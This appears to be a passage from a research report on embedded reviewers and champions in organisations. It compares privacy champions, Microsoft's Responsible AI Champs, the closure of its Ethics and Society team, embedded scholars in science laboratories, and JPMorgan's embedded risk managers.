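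These findings are suggestive at best, because Tahaei and colleagues interviewed 12 people who already cared about privacy and did not interview developers or test what they had learned. They suspect that champions gather in companies that value privacy, so conditions elsewhere may be worse. People who had given up on the role were also unlikely to be nominated. A company could check the claim about training by giving some developers a course and others a design review, then comparing what each group designs next.

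### Who takes responsibility for privacy

More recent studies suggest that many teams have not settled who is responsible for privacy. Prybylo, Haghighi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 362 people in 23 countries, including developers, product managers and testers, for *Evaluating Privacy Perceptions, Experience, and Behavior of Software Development Teams*. Product managers and security or privacy experts tended to define privacy as limiting disclosure, while developers and testers tended to define it as users' control over their information. Most testers relied on legal or privacy experts to protect users' data and knew little about privacy themselves.

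These definitions can lead to different decisions about the same product. If an app asks permission before sharing a user's contacts with advertisers, a developer may think the app protects privacy because the user had a choice. A product manager who defines privacy by what is disclosed may still object to the sharing. If neither raises the issue, each may assume the other has dealt with it.

A company can hire a privacy specialist without making clear what that person is responsible for. Samarin, Rao Narla and colleagues interviewed 27 American privacy engineers for *Defining Privacy Engineering as a Profession* (2025) and found that the role was loosely defined and that its duties, required skills and place in the organisation varied widely. Two companies could both report having an embedded privacy engineer even if one engineer reviews designs and the other writes software that deletes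 data.

People who take responsibility for privacy sometimes lack the power to do much about it. Yao, Cheng and Guo (2026), in *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law*, interviewed 12 user interface designers who advocated for privacy. Their biggest difficulties came from colleagues and clients with more power and resources, who might put business goals or technical development first. Five of the 12 had published articles or blog posts about privacy before the researchers contacted them, and several were freelancers, so this is another small, unusually committed group. The result is still discouraging for companies that hope enthusiasm will make up for a lack of authority.

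### Reviewing without a measure

A security reviewer can prove that a product has a flaw by breaking into a test version, but a privacy reviewer usually has to argue that users would object to something or that someone might misuse the data years later. The engineers can reply with a concrete estimate of how many weeks a change would take. One champion in Tahaei and colleagues' study said that privacy "feels a lot more abstract, when you're trying to argue for it".

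Another champion's team could not decide how large an "anonymity set" should be. This is a group of users whom the data does not distinguish from each other. If a group has k members and an outsider knows only that a person belongs to it, the outsider's chance of picking out that person's record is

1 / k

This is about 33% for a group of three and 1% for a group of 100. The formula gives the risk of identification, but not the level of risk the team should accept. It also leaves out some harms. If all 100 people in a group have the same illness, an outsider who knows that someone belongs to the group learns that the person has the illness without finding their record.

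American court rulings give reviewers little help in telling a team what these harms might cost the company. Waldman describes a case in which Google avoided liability for breaking a promise not to track people because the plaintiffs could not show how the tracking had hurt them. In another, a court dismissed claims over a data breach as "allegations of hypothetical, future injury".

The lack of a measure may also explain some of the narrowing that Waldman blames on executives. Reviewers can check whether a team has encrypted its data or published a notice, and they can easily defend these requirements in a meeting. Over time, a reviewer who wants to win arguments may stop raising anything else. Authority matters even more for privacy than for security, because a reviewer who can't prove the harm needs someone senior to take the concern seriously anyway. OpenAI's testers were in a similar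 position when they felt that GPT-4o was slightly off but the user trial looked good.

A company can reduce the problem by setting some standards in advance. If it requires every anonymity set to have at least 50 members, the number will be somewhat arbitrary, but reviewers will not have to argue for it again on each project. However, teams may treat 50 as proof of safety, even in cases like the shared illness.

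Reviewers can also collect evidence of what users think. *Lean Privacy Review* (2021) describes formal privacy reviews as slow and expensive, which often leaves practitioners to make decisions with little feedback from users. It proposes asking paid online workers, standing in for users, what concerns them about a company's plans to use data. A reviewer could use their answers to show the team that people object. The answers would not measure the harm, though, and people may fail to object to a practice because they don't understand it.

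It is often easier to ask why a team needs sensitive data at all than to prove that keeping it would hurt someone. One champion had seen designers review their data storage plans, realise they did not need the sensitive information, and use public data instead.

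## Microsoft's Responsible AI Champs

Microsoft modeled its system for checking AI products on the ones it already had for privacy, security and accessibility. A central office writes the rules and reviews the riskiest products, while part-time advisers called Responsible AI Champs help their own teams follow the rules. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for work on problems such as unfairness, unsafe behaviour and lack of transparency.

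Until March 2023, Microsoft also had an Ethics and Society team, whose specialists worked directly with product designers. Of Microsoft's teams, this one came closest to embedded review. The company cut it in stages, saying the work belonged inside the product teams, but kept its review gate and its champions.

### The central office and the Champs

Microsoft created its Office of Responsible AI in 2019. The office maintains the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook, and arranges training for all employees. A committee called Aether (AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research) advises the office and senior leaders, and an engineering team builds tools and writes technical instructions for product teams.

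In training material for other organisations, Microsoft says that leaders of engineering and field teams nominate Champs from their own staff. Champs do the role on top of a full-time job. They explain the company's principles to colleagues, help them follow the required practices, advise leaders about possible harms and escalate difficult questions. They focus on "informing decision-makers, instead of policing". A Champ who thinks a feature is dangerous can warn the product manager and alert the central office, but the job description includes no power to stop the work.

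Having leaders nominate champions has an advantage over relying on volunteers, because a leader who nominates someone has at least acknowledged the role. But a leader who wants fewer arguments can nominate someone agreeable.

Champs have a more definite job in Microsoft's own IT division. According to Microsoft, engineers there must register each AI project in an online tool during the design phase and name the Champ who should review it. Before launch, the engineers document the data the system will use, the harms it might cause and what they have done about them. If the project involves generative AI or a sensitive use, experts from the central office, security and privacy also review it. The division had more than 80 AI projects under way, including an assistant that tells employees what campus restaurants are serving.

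The Champ contributes knowledge of the project, and the central experts contribute some independence. Bank regulators accepted a similar division of labour for model developers.

IBM has a network of AI ethics "focal points" who, like Microsoft's Champs, belong to the business units whose projects they screen. They handle routine questions and refer harder cases to a central AI Ethics Board.

### What must go to the central office

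Teams must report a product to the central office as a "sensitive use" if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three criteria:

- It could have a major effect on someone's legal status or opportunities in life, as with software that decides which patients get healthcare first.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as with a safety alert system in a factory.
- It could restrict people's human rights, as with cameras in public spaces that might limit the right to assemble.

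The office can then impose requirements beyond those in the Standard. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* gives the example of Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the developers left the feature off by default and required radiologists to approve every draft before it could enter a patient's record. In another case, the team building a voice feature for Microsoft's Copilot assistant added a check that blocks speech that differs too much from the available voices, to prevent the system from mimicking a real person.

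Microsoft chose these examples and does not say what the developers had planned before the review. The examples are still better evidence of influence than anything Microsoft reports about individual Champs, because they name a product, a risk and a safeguard.

The central office now has far more to review. Product teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert guidance in 2024. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), they submitted nearly 2,500 between July 2025 and June 2026. The office also handled more than 450 sensitive uses in those 12 months, out of just over 1,900 since 2019. More than 30% of the 450 involved AI agents or similar systems that act with some autonomy.

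To cope with this volume, Microsoft changed how it sorts the generative AI cases. Employees now answer a few factual questions about their product, and software uses the answers to select the requirements. Microsoft has added quality checks, but the sorting still depends on what the product team writes, so a Champ could be especially useful here. For example, a team might describe its product as a general office assistant when the Champ knows that the first customer plans to use it to rank job applicants. The Champ could correct the form before the software selects the wrong requirements.

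### How the Champs' role has changed

Microsoft launched the Champs programme in 2020 and later added more senior roles above it. Each division now has a corporate vice president who is accountable for following the rules, a division lead who runs the process, and lead Champs who coordinate the other Champs. The vice presidents sit on a Responsible AI Council led by Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer.

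These layers give Champs more people to turn to when their manager disagrees with them. But the lead Champ, the division lead and the vice president all belong to the division that wants to release the product. To reach someone outside it, a Champ has to go to the central office, whose head reported to Smith in 2023. Employees can also use Microsoft's whistleblowing process, which the company updated to cover AI concerns in the year before its 2026 report.

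The Champs have also become more involved in the review process. In 2024 Microsoft enlisted them and other employees to prepare product teams for review, often by showing them the central tools and helping with documentation. The 2026 report describes the Champs as supporting "day-to-day implementation" of the Standard. Their help probably gives reviewers clearer information, but it can also turn a Champ into a coach who helps the team pass. Microsoft's security advisers had a similar double role.

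Members of Microsoft's responsible AI community who build custom systems for customers referred about 30% of the sensitive uses reviewed centrally in the year to June 2026, or roughly 135 cases. Microsoft does not say how many of these employees were Champs. The rules required employees to report such cases, so the figure shows that they followed the procedure, not that they objected to projects their managers wanted.

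Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (May 2023) gives the clearest indication of the network's size. Nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. For the other 220 or so, it was a core part of a wider job, but the company did not say how many of them were Champs.

### The end of the Ethics and Society team

Microsoft gave those staff numbers partly in response to criticism over the Ethics and Society team. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A former member said people would read the central office's principles and say "I don't know how this applies". The team showed them how, and wrote rules where none existed. It also created a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers imagine the harm a product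 might do.

In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and transferred most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that Scott and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were pressing to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. He said the team was "evolving" rather than going away, with more of the work moving into individual product teams. On March 6, 2023, the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

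The team had recently warned about Bing Image Creator, which generates images from text. In testing, a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images that were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in its test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

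Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft may have made other changes. Either way, closeness to the designers had helped the specialists with the first two steps of a successful review, seeing the problem and recognising it before launch. It had not helped with the third step because, by their own account, they could not get the company to adopt their remedies.

Microsoft replied that its responsible AI work had grown elsewhere. It had invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models to business customers, and had moved former Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams. The final closure affected seven people. Microsoft said it had learned from experience which structures worked best for spreading responsible AI across the company.

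This is a reasonable argument for embedding, and the growth in staff may well be real. But a headcount doesn't show whom the staff work for. A specialist who moves into a design team may talk to designers more often, but may also get a manager who needs objections kept short to meet deadlines. The specialists would have been embedded reviewers if the Office of Responsible AI had kept control of their pay and appraisal after the move, but Microsoft has not described any such arrangement.

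The original team was not very independent either. It belonged to the company's AI organisation, and the vice president who cut it was under pressure to ship AI products. Scott, whom Montgomery named as a source of that pressure, also helps lead the council that oversees responsible AI. This gives the council a member with the authority to delay a launch, but he would have to challenge his own timetable to do so. OpenAI's later reorganisations of its safety staff raise similar questions about who makes such decisions.

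### The personal risk of raising concerns

Champs and ethics specialists at other companies describe the same pressure to launch. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former AI ethics staff at technology companies. They contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the people most worried about speaking may be missing from the study.

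The interviewees mostly found product teams friendly, but they had to rely on persuasion because senior managers gave them little authority. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Product teams also tended to consult the interviewees late, for example after training a model, when changes were expensive.

Ethics staff relied on persuasion, so their coverage was uneven. They worked closely with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that were indifferent or annoyed. One director told the researchers that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because the company was "well-managed". Academics had repeatedly criticised that company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about responsible AI teams.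 Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company.

Frequent reorganisations made persuasion even harder because they broke up the relationships it depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months. Reorganisations can break up a Champ's network of contacts just as easily, even if the company keeps the programme.

Speaking up could put a career at risk. One interviewee called being loud about slowing a product "a risky thing to do", because the process did not provide for it. Another had started his company's AI ethics work and then left. He expected that he would discover a serious problem close to a launch and have to tell everyone, with no protection if they blamed him. Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely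 reported.

A few interviewees worked at companies where every project began with an impact assessment and a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". They usually liked this formal process. A rule that sends a project to a committee protects the person who refers it, because they can say they had to follow the procedure. This protection may be the most valuable feature of Microsoft's system for a Champ.

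### What companies reward

*Walking the Walk* mostly covers people who had ethics in their job description. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) also covers people who did the work unofficially, which makes it more relevant to Champs. The researchers interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven were volunteering time outside their official job, and 14 worked alone.

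Employers seldom rewarded this work. Volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews, and most interviewees said they had no measure that captured its value. Specialists inside product teams often had to describe their results in terms of clicks, new users or customers lost. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model due for release. Some of those volunteers had risked their promotions.

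Even a sympathetic manager would still find a Champ's work hard to measure. Suppose a Champ correctly judges that a feature has a one-in-ten chance of causing serious harm. If the team launches it anyway, nine times out of ten no serious harm will follow, and the Champ will look alarmist. If the team delays the launch by a month, everyone will see the delay but not the harm it prevented. A manager who appraises Champs by results will therefore tend to undervalue good warnings. It would be fairer to ask whether the warning was well argued on the evidence available at the time.

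Several interviewees also thought that their seniority made colleagues listen to their concerns. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team said that "more senior people are making the decisions". A company that gives the Champ's role to junior staff will probably get less from it.

Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups said that companies needed a way to veto an AI system. They wanted the veto to be final and to be available to people and committees at different levels, from employees with whistleblower protection to board members. Microsoft's Champs have no comparable power. Giving every Champ a veto would probably be a mistake, since a single overcautious person could block a useful product. A more modest power to pause a release until the central office replies would still prevent a team from launching before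 a Champ's objection was answered.

These interviews are several years old, and neither group of researchers chose interviewees at random. A more recent paper, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that the work had become more professional and routine, but that practitioners often still lacked training and support from their organisations. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

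### Does a Champ change the product?

Of those 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers therefore know a lot about how responsible AI staff feel about their work and very little about its effect on products. They also know less about the colleagues Champs are supposed to influence. According to *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), most research has dealt with champions, and it is unclear whether methods that help them would work for people who are not already motivated.

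No public source shows how often a Champ's concern has changed or stopped a project at Microsoft. The company publishes other figures, such as the 99% of employees who completed an ethics course that covers responsible AI, but these measure activity rather than effects on projects. Microsoft also says that it declines or limits some sensitive uses, but does not state how often in its description of the process.

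Microsoft could probably measure how well its Champs' reviews work. The IT division's tool already logs every project and guides it from the first assessment to the final review. The company could count how many designs changed after a Champ's review, and central experts could re-examine a random sample of the projects that Champs had passed. If they checked 50 and found serious problems in five, Microsoft could roughly estimate that one in ten approvals was a mistake. It could then compare the results for Champs who have a senior manager's backing with the results for those who do not.

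## Social scientists and ethicists placed in research laboratories

Microsoft's Champs review products that have an intended use and a launch date. Research plans change as results come in, so a project that a board approved in January may be rather different by June. Someone who visits every week can ask about each change as the researchers make it. Since the mid-2000s, social scientists and philosophers have tried this, mostly in university laboratories working on nanotechnology and biology.

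Many of these visitors were doctoral students with outside funding, and the laboratories let them in as guests. Most were neither embedded reviewers nor champions. The laboratories did not pay them but could stop inviting them. Outside assessors at AI companies are in a similar position.

### Four boxes on a sheet of paper

Erik Fisher developed the best-documented method, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), while working as an "embedded humanist" among engineers at the University of Colorado. A 2003 US law had called for research on ethical and environmental concerns to influence the direction of nanotechnology, and Fisher wanted to know how it could do so in practice. He focused on what he calls the "midstream", the period after a funder approves a project and before regulators see a product.

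A STIR visitor typically spends 12 weeks in a laboratory, watching experiments, attending meetings and regularly taking researchers through a "decision protocol", a sheet of paper divided into four boxes. Anthony Stavrianakis, an anthropologist who used the protocol in a Swiss laboratory, explains the boxes in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)* (2015). An opportunity is any situation that calls for a decision, considerations are whatever bears on that decision, alternatives are the available courses of action, and the outcome is what the researcher chooses.

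In *Laboratory Engagements*, Fisher (2008) fills in the boxes for a graduate student who was trying to grow carbon nanotubes (microscopic cylinders of carbon) inside a fibre. Growing them requires a catalyst, and the student was using ferrocene, an iron compound.

| Box | The student's answers |
|---|---|
| Opportunity | Whether nanotubes would grow in a fibre |
| Considerations | The fibre's size and properties, the procedure, and the lack of any known use |
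| Alternatives | At first only ferrocene, later "maybe ferrofluid" |
| Outcome | Ferrocene failed and ferrofluid worked |

The change began when the student remarked that ferrocene was "messy". Fisher asked what else might work, and they returned to the question over several weeks. According to Stavrianakis, the laboratory director's design had specified only ferrocene. The student eventually tried ferrofluid, a liquid containing tiny magnetic particles, which was better for the experiment and the environment. The student also changed how the laboratory disposed of waste, modified the experimental set-up and wrote safety rules.

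The student's 2007 dissertation describes growing nanotubes with ferrofluid, so Fisher's notes are not the only evidence of the switch. The dissertation's abstract doesn't explain why the student switched, though. The student might have looked for another catalyst anyway, since the ferrocene experiment had failed.

Fisher worked closely with three researchers in that laboratory, and only this one changed any safety or environmental practices. Fisher had not pressed for changes. A summary in *Nanotechnology and society* describes his aim as making researchers aware that they could alter their decisions.

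### Why some biologists put their lab coats back on

Daan Schuurbiers used the same protocol with biologists in Delft, in the Netherlands, and Tempe, Arizona. He spent 8 to 12 hours a week in each laboratory and followed four doctoral students in all (Schuurbiers 2011, *What happens in the Lab*). He noticed that several researchers put on plastic gloves to keep acrylamide, a harmful chemical, off their skin, then opened cupboards with the gloves still on.

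Schuurbiers raised this when one of the groups invited him to present his findings at his last laboratory meeting. The researchers had a heated debate, which moved on to lab coats. Some felt strongly that people should follow the safety rules, although hardly anyone wore a coat. A few days later, several members of the group had started wearing theirs again. One wrote to Schuurbiers that chemicals had often dripped on his clothes while his coat lay "clean and ironed on my chair". He had been meaning to wear it but expected raised eyebrows. After the presentation he saw a colleague in a coat and decided to be the second to wear one.

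These researchers already knew the safety rule. Schuurbiers made it easier for them to follow it in front of colleagues. A group member could have made the same remark but would have had to keep working with everyone afterwards, whereas Schuurbiers was about to leave.

In other conversations, researchers shared information that a review board would probably never have received. One student in Delft had to choose between putting a human gene or a mouse gene into a micro-organism. He discussed only technical factors with his supervisors, but he told Schuurbiers that he had chosen the mouse gene partly because it felt "safer", since the alternative would put "a piece of human in a micro-organism". Discussing this moral reservation didn't change the experiment.

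Fisher doubted that such conversations were enough and wanted to see consequences. When Schuurbiers presented this example at a project workshop in 2010, Fisher asked, "Did this stick with someone?" Schuurbiers had also interviewed a comparison group of four students whom he did not follow, but his article does not compare the two groups' final answers.

### Counting changes in 30 laboratories

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded Fisher to test the method more widely. The project coordinated 30 studies in 13 countries, covering fields such as synthetic biology and neuroscience. According to Fisher's final report, which the grants database Grantome reproduces, researchers came to see their work differently in 93% of the studies, discussed values more in 83%, and made practical changes to their procedures or the direction of their research in 66%.

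The visitors were free to ignore the protocol, and some did. Fisher gives percentages for each group, from which one can work out the number of studies that recorded a change in research practice:

| Use of the protocol | Studies | Studies recording a change |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

This difference is too large to be due to chance, but the protocol may not have caused all of it. A laboratory that distrusts its visitor is unlikely to sit down for regular sessions or to act on the visitor's questions. The completed sheets also record how decisions developed, so a visitor without them could easily miss a change that another visitor would have written down.

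The embedded scholars themselves recorded the changes that their questions were supposed to produce. Most were doctoral students with a dissertation to write, and Fisher was reporting to his funder on a method he had invented. The count would be more convincing if it came from someone outside the project who compared laboratory notebooks without knowing which researchers had hosted an embedded scholar.

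Even an accurate count would not show how often the research became safer. One laboratory shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours, which is useful but has little to do with risk. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2011) describes another case, in which a researcher was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. Tests of the wet cycle had found nothing. The researcher switched to the dry cycle, which had come up in an earlier protocol session, and got much more revealing results. Those results could matter to people who eat off the plates, but the switch also improved the experiment itself.

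The 30 studies are therefore reasonable evidence that questions asked during research can change the research, but weaker evidence that they make researchers give up something they want.

### When a change costs the researcher something

In one study that tested this more directly, a researcher stopped throwing nanomaterials out with the ordinary rubbish after a conversation about waste. He called a meeting to decide whether they were hazardous, but the group could not settle the question. He told the visitor, Bastien Miorin, that the discussion might have been a "waste of time" because it had slowed his work without a clear benefit. He later began writing an opinion piece with Miorin, arguing that such discussions can expose gaps in policy that no single laboratory can fix.

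A year and a half after the study, the director of Schuurbiers's second laboratory said that some of the changes had lasted and others had not. According to Fisher and Guston, the director thought changes lasted only if they were connected to what the student wanted from the research.

This is only one director's impression, but it fits the other cases. The nanotube student got a working catalyst, and the detergent researcher got results. An AI researcher would probably be just as glad of a question that led to a fix for a failing training run, but may be less receptive to a suggestion to spend two weeks testing for a danger to other people.

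Schuurbiers acknowledged this limit, writing that a guest depends on the hosts' acceptance and cannot let criticism disrupt good relationships. If they disagree strongly about values, the guest has no "jurisdiction", a word he credits to Stavrianakis. The method may also work differently in companies, where managers can have more say over the direction of research. Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012) noted that few people had examined whether the method suited industry.

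Stavrianakis had a more basic objection. At his laboratory in Basel, he took out a blank protocol sheet more than a hundred times. In one session, a researcher called Giovanni discussed how to bring an antibiotic to market when few drug companies were investing in antibiotics. Giovanni suggested making enough of the drug for clinical trials and looking for partners, possibly including cosmetics companies, because the drug also worked against acne. He saw no conflict if a project that had begun as a response to drug-resistant infections became a skin treatment. Stavrianakis typed up the sheet and gave him a copy, hoping to provoke further thought. About a week later, Giovanni told Stavrianakis that a large pharmaceutical company had recruited him.

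Giovanni already understood his options and the pressures on him, so writing them down changed little. Stavrianakis argues that STIR justified its visitors by showing that they helped laboratories reach their own goals, which left little room to ask whether those goals were good. Fisher similarly wondered whether they were "simply doing the modern project better".

A laboratory could accept this criticism and still find the visits worthwhile, because someone at the bench is well placed to ask which catalyst to use. Someone with the power to refuse funding should decide whether the laboratory pursues a line of research at all.

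### The breakdown at SynBERC

Stavrianakis also belonged to a group that was supposed to have a larger role at the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), a coalition of laboratories led by the University of California, Berkeley. The NSF had granted the centre about $23.3 million and required it to study the ethical, security and social aspects of its work. The centre hired Paul Rabinow, a Berkeley anthropologist, to study these aspects and report to its top administrators. According to OpenWetWare's *Rabinow lab*, his group planned to "design and develop collaborative ethical practices" with the scientists.

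The arrangement had failed by 2011. A New York Times article, which appears in GMWatch's *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011), gives both sides' accounts. Rabinow said he had proposed practical ways to improve security and preparedness in memos, papers and private conversations with Jay Keasling, the centre's director, and that Keasling had largely ignored them. He called the scientists "profoundly irresponsible" and feared that someone could order harmless-looking DNA sequences and assemble them into a deadly virus.

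Keasling said Rabinow had failed to communicate what he wanted to do and then failed to do it. Keasling called the idea of a terrorist ordering customised sequences "kind of far-fetched" and said synthetic biologists policed themselves. Kevin Costa, the administrative director, complained that Rabinow never produced a practical handbook that scientists and companies could understand. Companies had also asked for advice on communicating with the public after a disaster, and Costa said they never got it. Rabinow replied that his work was not hard to understand and that a communication plan was not his responsibility.

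The NSF sided more with the centre. In March 2010 it described parts of the security research as "primarily observational in nature" and called for a change in leadership. Six months later, Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer and SynBERC's strategic director, replaced Rabinow as head of this work. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011. Three of his doctoral students also left.

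Both sides agree that the centre didn't put Rabinow's proposals into practice, though an outsider can't tell from these accounts how good the proposals were. Costa's explanation is plausible. He said the biologists were looking to Rabinow to lead, while "he was waiting for the bioscientists to show more enthusiasm". Rabinow's group had set out to rethink how ethics and science relate, but the administrators wanted a handbook, and nobody seems to have settled which of these the job was.

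Rabinow had more formal standing than a STIR visitor. He received about $723,000 over five years, and he had a route to the director and a funder that insisted on his subject. None of this obliged the biologists to act on his advice. When the NSF did use its influence, Rabinow lost his post. If the director had been required to answer each recommendation in writing, with reasons, the NSF would at least have been able to tell whether the advice was bad or the scientists had ignored good advice.

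### Embedded ethics in Munich

In July 2020, Stuart McLennan, Alena Buyx and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere proposed a similar role for AI projects, called "embedded ethics", in which ethicists would belong to the development team from the start. McLennan, Fiske and colleagues applied the idea to medical AI in *Embedded ethics* (2022). They thought developers in that field needed practical help to anticipate, identify and address ethical problems. The high-level principles that many organisations had already published did not give developers enough guidance.

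According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the highest standard is to have one or more ethicists as dedicated members of the project team. Teams with less money could instead hold regular discussions with an ethicist, as long as these begin when the team first conceives the system. The proposal draws on the ethics panels that advise hospitals. It also distinguishes the ethicists' work from efforts to make a product more marketable, which could amount to "ethics washing".

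TUM tried the approach in a pilot with its robotics school and its centre for the study of technology in society, according to TUM's *Prof. Alena Buyx speaks of the integration of ethics*. The project's researchers joined development teams at the university. The Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation funded the project, according to the science news service idw, so the money did not have to come from the engineers' own budget. This gives an ethicist some protection, because an annoyed project leader cannot stop paying them.

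The robotics school was also an unusually friendly place to start, because its director, Sami Haddadin, had supported embedded ethics from the beginning and co-authored both papers. His support must have made access easier, but success there would not show how an ethicist would fare with a director who saw the role as a nuisance. The same problem arises when security champions volunteer from teams that already care about security.

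There is less evidence for embedded ethics than for STIR. The 2020 and 2022 papers propose ways to place an ethicist but don't test whether the ethicist changes the design. A useful evaluation would need a record of disagreements like the one suggested for security champions. The advice that teams rejected would matter most, because STIR's guests already showed that researchers will accept advice that helps them.

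Supporters of embedded ethics did not expect it to be enough. TUM's *Professor Alena Buyx on the embedded ethics approach in AI development* warns that it "alone will not suddenly make AI 'turn ethical'", and that doing so would also require laws, codes of conduct and perhaps state incentives. STIR's visitors were weakest when a change did nothing for the research. A legal requirement would help an embedded ethicist in those cases, because the team would have to make the change anyway.

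## Risk managers inside JPMorgan's business units

Unlike the scholars who visited laboratories as guests, a bank's risk managers have permanent jobs, numerical limits to enforce and a chief risk officer who can back them. JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, has long placed some of its risk managers inside its business units. In June 2012, two Harvard researchers presented its private bank as a good example of this practice. A month earlier, JPMorgan had disclosed heavy losses in its Chief Investment Office, which also had its own risk managers. Those losses eventually reached about $6.2 billion.

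### Why some risk staff sit with the traders

Kaplan and Mikes argue in *Managing Risks* (2012) that companies need different kinds of risk function depending on how their risks arise and how fast they change. They describe three kinds: independent experts, facilitators and embedded experts.

At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds spacecraft, a board of independent experts challenges the engineers' designs. It needs to meet only once or twice a year because the laws of nature don't change. The board also sets the reserve of money and time for each component. A small extension of an earlier mission might need a financial reserve of 10 to 20%, and a component that has never worked on Earth might need 50 to 75%. JPL has deferred or cancelled projects that could not cover the reserve.

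Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, uses facilitators. Its business is stable, but risks can build up unnoticed across many departments. A small central team runs dozens of workshops a year, in which employees vote anonymously on how likely and how serious each risk is. When the company allocates capital, it favours projects that reduce the main risks, so managers have a reason to report risks instead of hiding them.

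Kaplan and Mikes recommend that investment banks embed risk experts to work side by side with the managers who make the deals. Neither of the other two arrangements would suit an investment bank, because a single deal can change its risks overnight.

An AI laboratory's projects are technically ambitious, like JPL's, but its risks are changeable, like a bank's, because each new result can alter them. Kaplan and Mikes's reasoning implies that it should embed its reviewers. A board that controls the reserve can stop a project without having to win an argument, so the laboratory might still want to borrow JPL's budget rule.

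### Three trades at the private bank

JP Morgan Private Bank, which invests money for wealthy clients, adopted the embedded model in 2007. Its risk managers reported both to executives in the business and to a central, independent risk function. Because the risk managers met the portfolio managers face to face, they could keep asking "what if" questions and test how each proposed trade would affect the whole portfolio in a crisis.

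Gregoriy Zhikarev, one of these risk managers, gave Kaplan and Mikes an example. A portfolio manager brings him three trades, and the bank's risk model shows that all three add to the same type of risk. Nine times out of ten, the portfolio manager says this was not the intention, and they redesign the trades together.

Some arithmetic shows why a portfolio manager might miss the problem. Suppose the profit or loss on each trade has a standard deviation (a measure of how widely it varies) of s, and the correlation between any two trades is ρ. The standard deviation of the three together is

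s × √(3 + 6ρ)

If s is $10 million and the trades are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the total is about $17 million. If ρ rises to 0.9, the total is about $29 million, although no single trade has become riskier. Correlations tend to rise in a crisis, so three trades that look diversified in a calm month may all lose money at once.

Zhikarev's help resembles that of the laboratory visitors. The portfolio manager had taken on a risk by accident and was glad to get rid of it. The other one case in ten is a better test of the arrangement, because the manager presumably wants the risk. Kaplan and Mikes do not describe what happened in those cases.

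Kaplan and Mikes warn that embedded risk managers may "go native", joining the inner circle of the unit's leaders and becoming "deal makers rather than deal questioners". The double reporting line is supposed to help, since it gives the risk manager a second boss who doesn't profit from the deal. But a second boss is much less useful if the first one decides the risk manager's bonus, and in describing the private bank, Kaplan and Mikes don't say who set the risk managers' pay. They make the senior risk officer and, ultimately, the chief executive responsible for preventing capture.

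*The three lines of defence*, an editorial on the trade news site Risk.net, describes the opposite danger, that risk managers who keep their distance from the business may become wary of helping it solve its problems. It also notes that banks struggle to fit specialist risk managers who sit with a business line into the three lines model.

The favourable account is limited evidence. It gives no figures for losses avoided, and the example comes from a risk manager describing his own work. *JP Morgan's Loss* (2012), a commentary Kaplan wrote with Mikes after the losses became public, says the private bank also kept a separate group of independent risk managers alongside the embedded ones. The private bank's results therefore can't show how embedded staff would do alone.

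### The Chief Investment Office and its risk staff

The Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its assets grew fivefold in four years, to $374.6 billion in early 2012, according to Treasury & Risk (2012). A London unit of the office traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. The trades were meant to protect the bank if borrowers struggled to repay their debts. They became so large that other traders nicknamed Bruno Iksil, who placed many of them, the "London Whale".

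The bank's own task force published its findings in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations followed in March with a 300-page report and a large collection of internal emails. The task force has an obvious weakness as a source because, as Gandel (2013) pointed out in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, its views on Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, were by its own description "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". But the task force was harsher about the risk staff, and the Senate's account of their failings is broadly similar.

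The unit's risk managers, too, reported both to the bank's risk function and to the head of the unit, Ina Drew. In practice, the central risk function had little control over them. Clifford Rossi, a former banker, told American Banker that the trouble began when the unit could manage its own risk without really informing the rest of the bank. The unit's finance chief, who oversaw the staff checking the traders' valuations, had a "dotted line" to the bank's finance chief.

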